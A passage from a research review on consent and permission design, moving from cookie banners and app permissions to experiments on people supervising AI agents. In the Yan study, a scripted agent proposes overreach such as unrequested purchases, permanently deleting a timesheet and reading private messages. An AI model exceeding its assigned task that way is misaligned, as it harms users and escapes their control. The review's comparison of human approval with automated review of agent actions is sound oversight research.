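Cookie banners allow cleaner experiments than phone permissions because researchers can show different versions of the same request to different visitors. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, did this with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Position alone raised the share of visitors who interacted with the banner from 2.9 percent for a bar at the top of the page to 37.1 percent for a box in the lower left corner, probably because the box covered what they were trying to read.

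Pre-ticked boxes had a larger effect. The researchers compared visitors who accepted every optional cookie category with those who declined. They also obtained records of about 3 million decisions on 2,000 websites from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices.

| | Accepted, boxes initially empty | Accepted, boxes initially ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
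| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% | 98.84% |

The two columns can't both reflect what people wanted. Most visitors who responded submitted the form as they found it, so the site's owner had in effect chosen the answer. When the same site offered equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, more people accepted than declined, so the refusals in the first column don't show that almost nobody is willing to accept cookies.

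A follow-up survey asked visitors about the notice, but only 110 people answered. Of the 61 who had clicked on the notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, 13 said it was habit, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. Asked what "Decline" would do, 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the website and 12 thought it would make no difference. Clicks are weak evidence of what people want if they think refusing is impossible or useless.

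Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, studied the consent banners on 680 popular websites in the United Kingdom that used common consent software. Half the sites had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6 percent made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it. Only 11.8 percent met all three of the minimum conditions that the researchers based on European law: consent needed a positive act, refusing was as easy as accepting, and no optional box started out ticked. News sites appear to have been as bad or worse. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, inspected 300 consent notices from news outlets by hand. According to a later review, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), 297 of them used dark patterns, meaning designs that trick or push people into a choice.

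Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they normally visited. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page of the pop-up raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, and most participants were young and well educated. The researchers had told them to answer according to their preferences, which should have made them more careful than ordinary visitors, yet 93 percent of their interactions never went beyond the first page.

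The experiment also tested separate controls, which let people consent to some purposes or companies and refuse others instead of accepting or refusing everything together. Listing these options on the first page reduced consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. But most people still treated the choice as yes or no, and only 17 of 1,280 answers gave consent to a particular selection. This may be partly because the websites in the survey listed a median of 315 companies.

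### Withdrawal

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, tested whether this was true on the world's 200 most popular web domains between March and June 2024. They accepted cookies, looked for a way to withdraw consent, and recorded what happened in the browser.

Of the 158 sites that loaded, 33 required at least two steps to find the controls for withdrawing consent, although users could accept without searching. On 32 sites, withdrawal required another interface or medium. More seriously, on 69 of the 120 sites where the researchers could check, withdrawing consent did not reduce the number of advertising and analytics cookies.

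The researchers also examined 281 sites with consent software that stores the user's choice in a form that outsiders can read. Twenty-two of them still recorded consent after the user had withdrawn it. On 101 sites, outside companies that had received the original consent were never told that the user had withdrawn it. The user had done everything the site required and would have had no sign of the failure.

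A cookie left in a browser doesn't prove that a company kept using it, and Kancherla and colleagues describe their findings as potential violations. Thirty-six of the 158 sites had no apparent violation in their controls or cookies. Among the sites with consent software that offered withdrawal, just over half showed no problem in how they stored the choice or passed it on.

Withdrawing an app's access to a Google account doesn't depend on the app's cooperation in the same way, because Google can refuse its later requests. But few people check which apps have access. For *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users, then asked 214 of them to install a browser extension that displayed the apps linked to their accounts. Two thirds of the second group had given at least one outside app access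 to their account data. But 79 percent said they rarely or never reviewed such apps. The true share may be higher, since people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys.

After seeing the list, 95 percent of participants wanted a reminder to review it at least once a year. They were about six times as likely to want to keep an app if they had used it recently, so the researchers suggested that Google automatically withdraw access after a period of disuse.

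However, their worries did not match the risks well. They were more concerned about apps that could see personal information, such as an email address, than about apps that could read or change their email, calendar or stored files. Some assumed that Google had vetted the apps. A user like Joan might therefore worry less about her email agent's broad access because Google's name was on the consent screen.

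### Where people refused

Some people refuse consent even when the design makes refusing harder. In the pop-up experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, 34 percent of answers were "reject all", even though some versions hid that button. On the German shopping site, visitors refused cookies about as often when it took five or six extra clicks as when they had a single "Decline" button. Utz and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who want to refuse will make the extra effort.

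The Android installation screen failed most users but worked for some. One in five participants in the coffee-shop study could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Six of the 25 had learned about permissions from reviews, including some written by other users. Felt and colleagues suggest that an attentive minority could protect everyone else by reporting what they find.

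Apple's tracking prompt shows how a refusal can work on a much larger scale. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The user sees one question with two answers, and many people refuse. The refusal takes effect immediately because the phone's operating system withholds its advertising identifier from the app. Apple also forbids developers to withhold features from people who refuse. A dishonest developer can still try to recognize the phone by other means, but the main protection doesn't depend on the developer.

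Apple's prompt has several advantages over a cookie banner. It concerns one practice that people recognize and often dislike, and they lose little by refusing. The company that benefits from a "yes" doesn't design the buttons or carry out the user's choice, whereas on an ordinary website it usually does both or hires the firm that does.

### What should carry over to AI agents

The failures in these studies have different causes, and AI agents may make some of them milder and others worse.

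| Cause of failure | How it could arise with an AI agent | Compared with apps and websites |
|---|---|---|
| Reading cost | Long lists of scopes, settings and past actions | Lower if the agent's summaries are reliable |
| Poor understanding | Commands and scope names the user can't interpret | Better for familiar actions, worse for technical ones |
| Habituation | Permission prompts throughout a long task | Similar or worse |
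| Changed context | Access granted for one job and used in another | Worse |
| Bundled choices | A single scope for reading, sending and deleting | Similar |
| Steering by design | A prominent "always allow" or a permissive default | Similar |
| Failed withdrawal | Messages sent, data passed on, work handed to others | Worse |

The clearest improvement is that an agent can ask about a particular action in plain language at the moment it matters. Joan might not understand what a Gmail scope allows, but she would understand "Should I send this resignation letter to your manager?" Like Apple's prompt, the question is about one recognizable thing, and she loses nothing by saying no. It would protect her as long as the software waited for her answer and obeyed it. This works less well when a programmer's agent asks to run a command that the user can't interpret.

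Unlike an Android permission list, an agent can also explain its requests. But the explanation comes from the system seeking approval, and it may be wrong. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a confident account can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too readily. They add that a supervisor may see only the final result when the important event happened several tool calls earlier. A user who reads a clear, friendly summary might feel better informed than someone reading a list of Android permissions, but know no more about the risk.

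Changes of context are likely to cause more trouble with agents than with apps. Participants in the study by Wijesekera and colleagues judged requests largely by what each app was for. They thought 71 percent of the requests they would have allowed were necessary to the app's main function. This worked because an app such as an alarm clock has a fixed purpose, so a request for the user's location looks odd. An agent told to "take care of my mail" has no fixed purpose of this kind, and it might have a good reason to open the user's calendar, contacts or bank statement. The user therefore can't tell that a request is suspicious from the kind of data alone. She has to know what the agent is doing at that moment and why.

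The same open-endedness makes withdrawing access after disuse less effective. A forgotten agent can use its token every night, whereas a forgotten photo app may make no requests for a year. Google would have to track when the person last gave the agent instructions, not when the agent last used the account.

Habituation should carry over to agent prompts almost unchanged, because it depends on repetition rather than on what the prompt is about. Cookie banners usually appear once per site, while a single job for an agent may involve dozens of steps, most of them harmless, that could each trigger a prompt. The evidence from phones and websites is not enough to estimate reliably how quickly users' attention would fall under those conditions. Experiments with agent prompts and records of how often users approve them are better evidence.

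An agent could also handle consent requests. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes a system that learns a user's privacy preferences, answers routine cookie banners for her, and refers uncertain or risky cases back to her. She could review and reverse its decisions. This would address both the effort of reading notices and habituation to them, and a similar agent could screen permission requests from other agents.

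Freiberger's paper is a proposal without an experiment, and he acknowledges several dangers. The guardian agent could misread a policy, or its vendor could shape its choices to serve the vendor's interests. Its profile of the user would itself be sensitive data. He also doubts that the agent could legally consent for the user, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific, so he presents it as an aid to the user's decisions. The user would still have to authorize the agent, probably through a consent screen.

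## Experiments in which people set or approve an agent's permissions

In most of the privacy studies, a company wrote the request and the user could only accept or refuse it. Users of AI agents can also set rules in advance, which should spare them long notices and repeated prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people without a software background get better protection by doing so. They got worse protection, mainly because they used their rules to postpone decisions.

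### One day under three permission designs

In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults online, excluded people who worked in the software industry, and analyzed the results of 113 participants. Each supervised the same scripted agent through an imaginary day of email, errands and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which eleven, such as adding a trip to the calendar, replying to a dinner host, or booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

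Thirty-four people had per-action approval and allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. Another 44 had a form of automated review. Before the study, a model had compared each action with the task, cleared eight to run, and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The model could not block actions, so the user decided whether to allow each of those ten.

The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information), they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". Five actions, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt. Yan fixed the category of every action in advance, so mistakes by the classifier he tested separately could not affect the results.

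| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people with per-action approval (95 percent confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The agent completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design, so the stricter groups did not block more overreach by refusing everything.

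Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not clearly save time, since the 13-second difference between them and per-action approval could easily be due to chance. The saving should grow over a longer period, because a user sets the rules only once.

### What happened to the standing rules

The 35 participants set 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen participants chose "ask me first" for all four categories. The rules had to handle seven cases of overreach per participant, or 245 in total.

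| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask me first | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Nine tenths of the overreach that went ahead did so because the user approved it at the time. The "ask" setting places no limit on the agent, although it looks like a cautious middle option between "automatically" and "never". It postpones the decision, so the protection depends on how the user answers.

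Participants with standing rules approved 67 percent of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40 percent under per-action approval, although the prompts described the actions in the same words. They had the highest approval rate of any group for each of the seven actions. Selection may partly explain this, because people who strongly objected to some kind of action could choose "never" and so would not see a prompt about it. But selection can't account for the whole gap, because 60 percent of overreach went ahead under standing rules even if every automatic block counts as a refusal. Perhaps people took a prompt as a sign that the agent was respecting their rules, and so worried less about what it was asking for, but Yan did not ask them for their reasons.

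Yan also assigned people to the designs at random only at first, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to bring it closer in size to the others. These later participants might have differed from the earlier ones. However, when Yan reanalyzed only the 94 people from the randomized stage, the gaps were larger, at 25 and 19 points, so late recruitment does not seem to have produced the result. These estimates are less precise because only 16 of the 94 people had standing rules.

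### Were the approvals mistakes?

Yan judged each action by whether the task required it, but a person may want something the task didn't require. Of the 109 people who saw a prompt about calling the airport, 98 approved, which carelessness alone is unlikely to explain. Without the call, the approval rates fall to 32 percent for per-action approval, 40 percent for automated review and 61 percent for standing rules, so the gap remains.

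In agency law, a clear "yes" normally counts as authority, so in a sense overreach that a person approves is no longer overreach. The experiment therefore measured how readily people widen an agent's authority when it asks them to. The result is still worrying, because 17 of the 29 people with standing rules who saw the prompt about the timesheet agreed to delete it permanently, even though the timesheet had nothing to do with their trip.

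It might be better to judge mistakes by whether people contradicted their own wishes. Before the day began, Yan asked everyone how an assistant should handle eight example actions, two in each category. Later outcomes matched these answers about three quarters of the time under per-action approval and automated review. Standing rules did not reliably improve the match. In 56 cases, a prompt asked someone with standing rules to approve a request similar to an example of overreach they had earlier answered with "never". They approved 24. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, and others may have clicked without much thought.

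Participants could not lose money or embarrass themselves. A $25 lounge pass is easy to approve when it is charged to a fictional person's card, so real users might refuse more often. But the stakes were equally imaginary in every group, so they can't explain why one group approved more than another. A clearer limitation is that the designs differed in several ways at once, so the study can compare them only as wholes and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

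Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the least protective, and their ratings did not differ reliably. In a related experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident when they missed the defect, but they readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed. A company will therefore learn little about whether its permission system works by asking users whether they feel in control.

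### Catching one dangerous command

Yan's participants had a fairly easy task. They saw at most 18 prompts, all short sentences about familiar things, and more than a third of the actions deserved a second look. A programmer's agent may send dozens of technical requests, hardly any of them harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation.

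Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what it told them was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Claude Code's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

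Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a backup to the automated review. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring both the software and the person to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

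Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review's performance stayed flat. This is much more direct evidence of habituation than the recollections of phone users in a coffee shop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and the study didn't track anyone's attention over time. If impatient testers got through more prompts, some of the decline would reflect their impatience rather than fatigue.

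The headline comparison warrants caution, partly because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in an announcement that automated review would become the default. The announcement does not include the number of harmless commands that automated review blocked in the same test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

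The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs. A person whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6 percent may be too low an estimate for ordinary users. But that probably isn't the only reason the figure is low. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Anthropic reports that people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, though most of those requests are probably harmless.

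### What these catch rates are worth

By the earlier condition, a question is worth asking when *p·q·L* > *c*. The experiments give rough values for *q*, the chance that the user catches the error. If an interruption again costs 50 cents, these values imply the following thresholds.

| Catch rate (*q*) | Smallest loss worth a question if the agent is wrong 1 time in 20 | The same if it is wrong 1 time in 1,000 |
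|---|---|---|
| 60% (Yan, per-action approval) | $17 | $840 |
| 17% (Anthropic, early prompts) | $59 | $2,900 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic, all testers) | $74 | $3,700 |
| 5% (Anthropic, after 50 prompts) | $200 | $10,000 |

In the earlier $200 example, the expected loss was $10. At the average catch rate of 13.6 percent, asking the user prevents $1.36 of that loss, a gain of 86 cents after subtracting the cost of the interruption. After fifty prompts, the gain falls to zero. Asking can therefore be worthwhile and still leave the user almost unprotected, since $8.64 of the expected loss remains even at the average catch rate.

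The gap between 60 percent and 13.6 percent probably has several causes. "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a line of code. Yan also told participants that their job was to supervise a new assistant, and suspicious requests came up often enough to keep them alert. Joan's catch rate for "Send this resignation letter?" should be nearer Yan's figure for at least the first few questions of the day, but it might be nearer Anthropic's by the time she is asked to approve a two-hundredth newsletter.

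Automated review makes the user's own check less valuable because it removes most of the errors before she sees them. In Anthropic's experiment, a user who checked every step after the software had done so would have caught six errors in 1,053. In the $200 example, that second check is worth about six cents, far less than the interruption costs. The check would save money only if a mistake cost more than about $1,750.

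It would make more sense for the software to refer only a few serious cases to the user, who might then read them more carefully, but no experiment here tests that arrangement over a long session. Yan's automated-review group comes closest. Its participants saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten concerned overreach. This saved them time, but they approved slightly more overreach than the people who answered every prompt.

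### Predicting what the user would say

If people answer too many permission questions badly, software might learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explored this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* for decisions about whether an agent may share a piece of personal data with a tool. They recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two invalid responses. Participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, such as planning a trip or filing taxes, they chose whether the assistant should always share the data, share it this time, withhold it this time, or never share it. A quarter of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need.

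People's choices depended heavily on the subject of the request. They chose "always share" for 56 percent of requests about entertainment but 22 percent of requests about finance. Participants withheld their Social Security number in 46 percent of the cases where the task required it, but readily shared less sensitive items whether or not the tool needed them. Older people were less likely to choose "always share", and people more familiar with AI were more likely to.

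Oversharing was much more common than withholding necessary data. Nobody matched the researchers' judgment of what was necessary on every item, and fewer than one in five matched it on at least 90 percent. Participants shared unneeded data about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, compared with about 38 percent when they realized it wasn't. As in Yan's experiment, though, what a task requires is only one standard for judging these choices. A parent who withholds her child's name from an assistant may be making the choice she wants, even if a form has a field for it.

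Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from 7,563 of these decisions. A language model used each person's earlier choices and details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program added recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. Together, the two programs predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly.

For comparison, a program that always shared would have been right about 69 percent of the time. The predictor was right 66.9 percent of the time without any record of a person's earlier choices, and 77.7 percent of the time when it had their answers to between one and four earlier queries. The researchers also trained and tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out the cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again. Those were the decisions people found hardest to settle, and in Yan's experiment such decisions were the majority.

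The predictor would have shared data in 15.2 percent of the cases where the person had said never to share it, and withheld it in 14.8 percent of the cases where the person had said always to share it. It did worst on some of the most important data, such as payment details, where it was right 59 percent of the time, mainly because it withheld them when the user would have agreed to share. Those errors are safe, but they would make a shopping agent irritating to use. Accuracy also varied widely between users, averaging 97.6 percent for the fifth it predicted best and 69.7 percent for the fifth it predicted worst. It was right less than half the time for one person, who was generous with travel and health data but guarded about finance and shopping.

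A designer could let the predictor decide only when it is confident. At a strict confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it answered only a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the user. Even a perfect predictor would reproduce people's choices, including any tendency to overshare, so it could save Joan many clicks but would protect her no better than her own choices would.

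### Where in a task to put the question

The experiments so far take as given when an agent asks the user. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should ask during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise agents that booked travel, filled shopping carts, processed invoices, edited images and played a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants liked checking everything no better, and one said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

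When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, stepped through the agent's actions until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Checking often wastes time when nothing has gone wrong, while checking rarely makes each error slower to find and repair. Zhou and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula for the expected time to finish a task when the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*:

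*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀ · *R*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ · [*F*ₘ + *R*(*m* – 1)]

Here *C* is the time the check takes and *P*₀ is the chance that every step since *i* was right. *R* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given verified step. The sum covers each step *m* where the first error might have occurred. *P*ₘ is the chance that it occurred there, and *F*ₘ is the time needed to find it, correct it and redo the work. A program works backwards from the last step to choose the checks that minimize the total time.

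Errors accumulate quickly in this model. In the shopping task, the researchers assumed that the agent got each step right 87.5 percent of the time, so its chance of completing all eight steps without an error was about 34 percent (0.875⁸). At 99 percent per step, that chance would rise to 92 percent, and the agent would need fewer checks.

Forty-eight people then tried both approaches in a simulation of shopping, image editing and the cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked at the points the model chose and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The benefit came almost entirely from catching early errors. The intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 percent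 when the error came late.

This is good evidence that a few well-placed questions are better than a single review at the end. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the model measures only time. It assumes the agent can fix any error by redoing the work, but no one can take back a resignation letter after it has been sent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. In Joan's case, the best time for a question is just before the agent sends anything, even if asking then is very inefficient.

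The model also assumes that users who look at a faulty result will notice the fault. That was reasonable in the simulation, where six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people expected one. It would be a very poor assumption for Anthropic's testers. If people miss most errors at a checkpoint, the model's recommended timetable may be useless in practice, even if it is efficient in theory.

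### People or interfaces?

The rule screen in Yan's experiment gave people few options, so the results don't show that ordinary people can't set limits for an AI agent. A single answer about spending had to cover both the $35 ride that the user needed and the $25 lounge pass that she hadn't asked for. If she chose "never", she would have no ride, and if she chose "automatically", the agent would buy the pass. She couldn't allow a named purchase or set a maximum amount, so "ask" was the only sensible choice for anyone who wanted the ride but not the pass.

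Participants' earlier answers suggest that many had preferences that varied within a category, which a single rule for the whole category can't express. In 66 of the 140 person-category pairs, the person had answered the two examples differently, and 53 of those pairs ended up with an "ask" rule. When both answers were "automatically" or both were "never", half the pairs ended up with the matching rule.

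People seem more willing to decide in advance when the choice is specific. In the data-sharing study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, where each question concerned one piece of data and one tool, about 45 percent of answers were "always" or "never". In Yan's experiment, only 19 percent of the rules settled anything in advance. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a small experiment also suggests that specificity matters. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people an interface whose "always allow" option covered only a stated boundary, such as sending email to addresses at one company. They chose it 3.5 times as often as an ordinary "always allow" that covered the whole tool. Before the test, 13 of the 16 had said that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. The new interface let them keep doing this with less risk.

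Still, coarse categories don't explain everything that went wrong. All the private-information requests in Yan's simulated day were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. Twenty-three of 35 people chose "ask", which was reasonable since they didn't know what was coming. But each then saw two plain requests, to read their bank transactions and their private messages, and together they approved 32 of the 46. The category no longer mattered once people were deciding on individual requests, and a session of 18 actions is too short for serious fatigue.

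Those prompts didn't mention that the user hadn't asked for the action, so she had to remember the task and work that out herself. The model in the automated-review design had referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, but the prompt only named the action. Users might answer very differently if the prompt said, "You didn't ask for this, but I'd like to read your private messages," but nobody has tested that wording here.

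Anthropic's result is harder to attribute to design. Clearer wording would probably raise the 13.6 percent, but a person who has approved fifty harmless commands has learned to expect the next one to be harmless. So there is a strong case against relying on people's vigilance, but only a weak one that they can't set limits, because the experiments gave them little chance to do so. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the software could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. The user would then have to judge one narrow rule instead of a long series of prompts, and the software would have to apply the rule correctly.

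## Tests of software that turns users' wishes into enforceable rules

A user's wish limits an AI agent only after three steps. The user expresses the wish, software turns it into a rule that a computer can check, and something enforces the rule when the agent tries to act. Yan did the second step for his participants by deciding beforehand which rule covered each of the 18 actions. An agent connected to hundreds of tools needs software to make those decisions, and the software makes mistakes.

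### One sentence through three steps

Suppose Joan tells a shopping agent, "Never spend more than $50 without asking." This is far more precise than "tidy up my inbox", but it is still ambiguous. She might mean $50 per purchase or $50 per day. It is also unclear whether the limit includes shipping, which may raise the cost of a $45 pair of shoes to $53, or future subscription payments, which at $9.99 a month total about $120 a year.

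The derived rule has to settle these points, whether or not anyone notices. The simplest version would be:

*If a tool call makes a payment of more than $50, ask the user first.*

This rule applies the limit to each purchase separately, so the agent could buy three $40 items in a row without asking the user. It also works only if the software can tell which tool calls make payments. A tool that confirms a hotel reservation, for example, may charge a stored card without listing an amount among its inputs. Some payment services also count in cents, so the software might write the $50 limit as 5,000. If it then applied that number to a service that counts in dollars, a $4,000 purchase would go through.

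Enforcement fails if the agent can pay without triggering the check. For example, a rule attached to the payment tool does nothing when the agent fills in a checkout page in a browser. A daily limit also needs a running total of spending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps one, but its guarantee assumes that the software decides on actions one at a time. Otherwise, two parts of an agent could each check the same $50 balance and each spend $40. Even when everything works, the rule only produces a question, which Joan may answer carelessly.

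### How 21 proposed systems handle the steps

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let permissions differ between users, nearly all from research papers. They sorted the systems by how each one handles the three steps. The table shows the main approaches, and some systems are counted in more than one row.

| Step | Approach | Systems |
|---|---|---|
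| Expressing the wish | The user writes in plain language | 6 |
| | The user picks from fixed options | 5 |
| | The user states nothing | 5 |
| | The user labels data or requests as private or public | 3 |
| | The user writes structured rules or code | 3 |
| Deriving the rule | The user's own choice is the rule | 9 |
| | A model predicts the rule from the task or context | 7 |
| | A model translates the user's words | 4 |
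| | Ordinary code translates the user's choice | 2 |
| Enforcing the rule | Ordinary code checks each action | 12 |
| | A model judges actions or writes the checking code | 7 |
| | The user decides as each case arises | 3 |

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems for three qualities. Twelve systems demand little effort from the user. Eleven state their rules in a formal language, where each rule has one definite meaning. Twelve enforce rules without relying on an AI model's judgment. They found no system with all three qualities.

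The review's own lists contradict this in one case, a system called FORGE that appears under all three headings. Its users write policies in plain language, it turns them into formal rules, and ordinary code enforces them. The review doesn't explain why FORGE falls short, so it is safer to conclude that the combination is rare. It is probably rare because the easiest way to spare users effort is to have a model guess or translate what they want, and a formal rule based on a wrong guess specifies exactly something the user didn't want.

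Formal rules also don't guarantee correct enforcement. Michael and Roesner point out that nobody has mathematically verified the enforcement code of any of these systems, although it is a small part of an agent and would be a sensible place to start.

The proposals are weakest at letting users withdraw permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two turn the user's answers into policy but give her no way to undo it. Commercial agents did better on this point, though with serious exceptions.

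Removing a permission may not end the access it granted. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that converts a sentence such as "grant access to calendar for July" into a formal permission, which the user can correct before accepting it. If a user has granted two permissions that both cover October and removes one, the agent can still access October through the other. The system leaves the user to keep track of such overlaps, so after removing a permission she would need to check what the agent can still do.

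### Translating plain language

*Options, Not Clicks*, which found that narrower "always allow" choices were popular with users, also tested plain-language limits. In its system, ConLeash, a model drafts a formal rule from the user's sentence. In a separate step, a model writes test cases, such as an upload the rule should block. A logic program runs the rule on these cases, and if any result is wrong, the model tries again.

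The 16 participants wrote three limits each, and *Options, Not Clicks* reports that ConLeash correctly translated and enforced 45 of the 48. The three failures came from two people whose wording was too vague, as in "don't touch my photos". Enforcing that limit requires specifying which files count as photos and whether backing them up counts as touching them.

Forty-five out of 48 is encouraging, but the participants wrote limits for prepared tasks in which it was fairly obvious what to protect. One limit, about a tax form, was "never send the w2 file to others". A larger test used 141 sequences of tool calls, each of which broke a user's limit at least once. ConLeash caught 341 of the 356 forbidden steps. It handled every step correctly in 86 percent of the sequences that used one service and 74 percent of those that used several.

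Most of the misses involved limits that ConLeash's rule language can't express. To enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", the software would have to identify which email addresses belong to the user's organization, and the language has no term for that. The language can't express "allow for today" either.

The built-in test cases offer limited protection against misreading because a model writes them as well as the rule. If both treat Joan's $50 limit as $50 per purchase, the rule will pass every test. Only Joan can correct the mistake, and she needs to see what the rule would do.

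Showing users a couple of examples may not be enough for them to predict how their rule will apply. Tonni and Shahid (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, gave 20 people a story about someone who buys a desk for a temporary workspace. Each person chose when an assistant could use that purchase in later recommendations: never, only for the same task, or for any task. They then saw one use that their rule allowed and one that it blocked, and predicted how the rule would apply to two new cases, a lamp for the workspace and a bookcase for a new apartment. Ten of the 20 got at least one wrong or weren't sure. Four people expected their rule to allow a use that it blocked, and four expected it to block a use that it allowed.

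The blocked example was part of the problem. Every available rule would have blocked it, so people could learn nothing from it about the rule they had chosen. For one of the rules Tonni and Shahid analyzed, 36 of the 39 possible pairs of examples had this flaw. Three or four well-chosen examples would have been enough to identify any rule in their basic editor exactly.

Likewise, a preview in which the agent stops before a $500 purchase would tell Joan almost nothing about how the software applies her limit, since any reading of her sentence would stop that purchase. A preview with two $30 purchases on the same afternoon would show whether the software applies the limit per day. Tonni and Shahid tested only classmates and friends, half of whom finished within 41 seconds, and had no comparison group. Whether better examples would improve people's predictions remains untested.

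### Recognizing which actions a rule covers

Even a well-worded rule against deletion fails if the software doesn't recognize that a tool deletes things. Independent developers write many of the tools that agents use, and nobody checks that the tools' names and descriptions are complete. Alongside his experiment with people, Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. A model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as send, spend or delete. The program then applies the user's "allow", "ask" or "never" rule to each call.

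To test the labels, Yan had three people independently classify 120 tools. He used 20 of them to improve the model's instructions and kept the other 100 for the test. The model produced exactly the same set of labels as the people for 69 percent of those 100 tools and got the main label right for 90 percent.

The gap between the two figures matters because one tool can do several things. A calendar tool might cancel a meeting and email everyone invited. If the model labels the tool only "delete", a rule against sending messages won't stop the emails.

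Simpler methods did worse. This comparison covers all 120 tools, including the 20 that Yan used to tune the model.

| Method | All labels correct | Main label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the most similar tool's labels | 43.3% | 45.8% |

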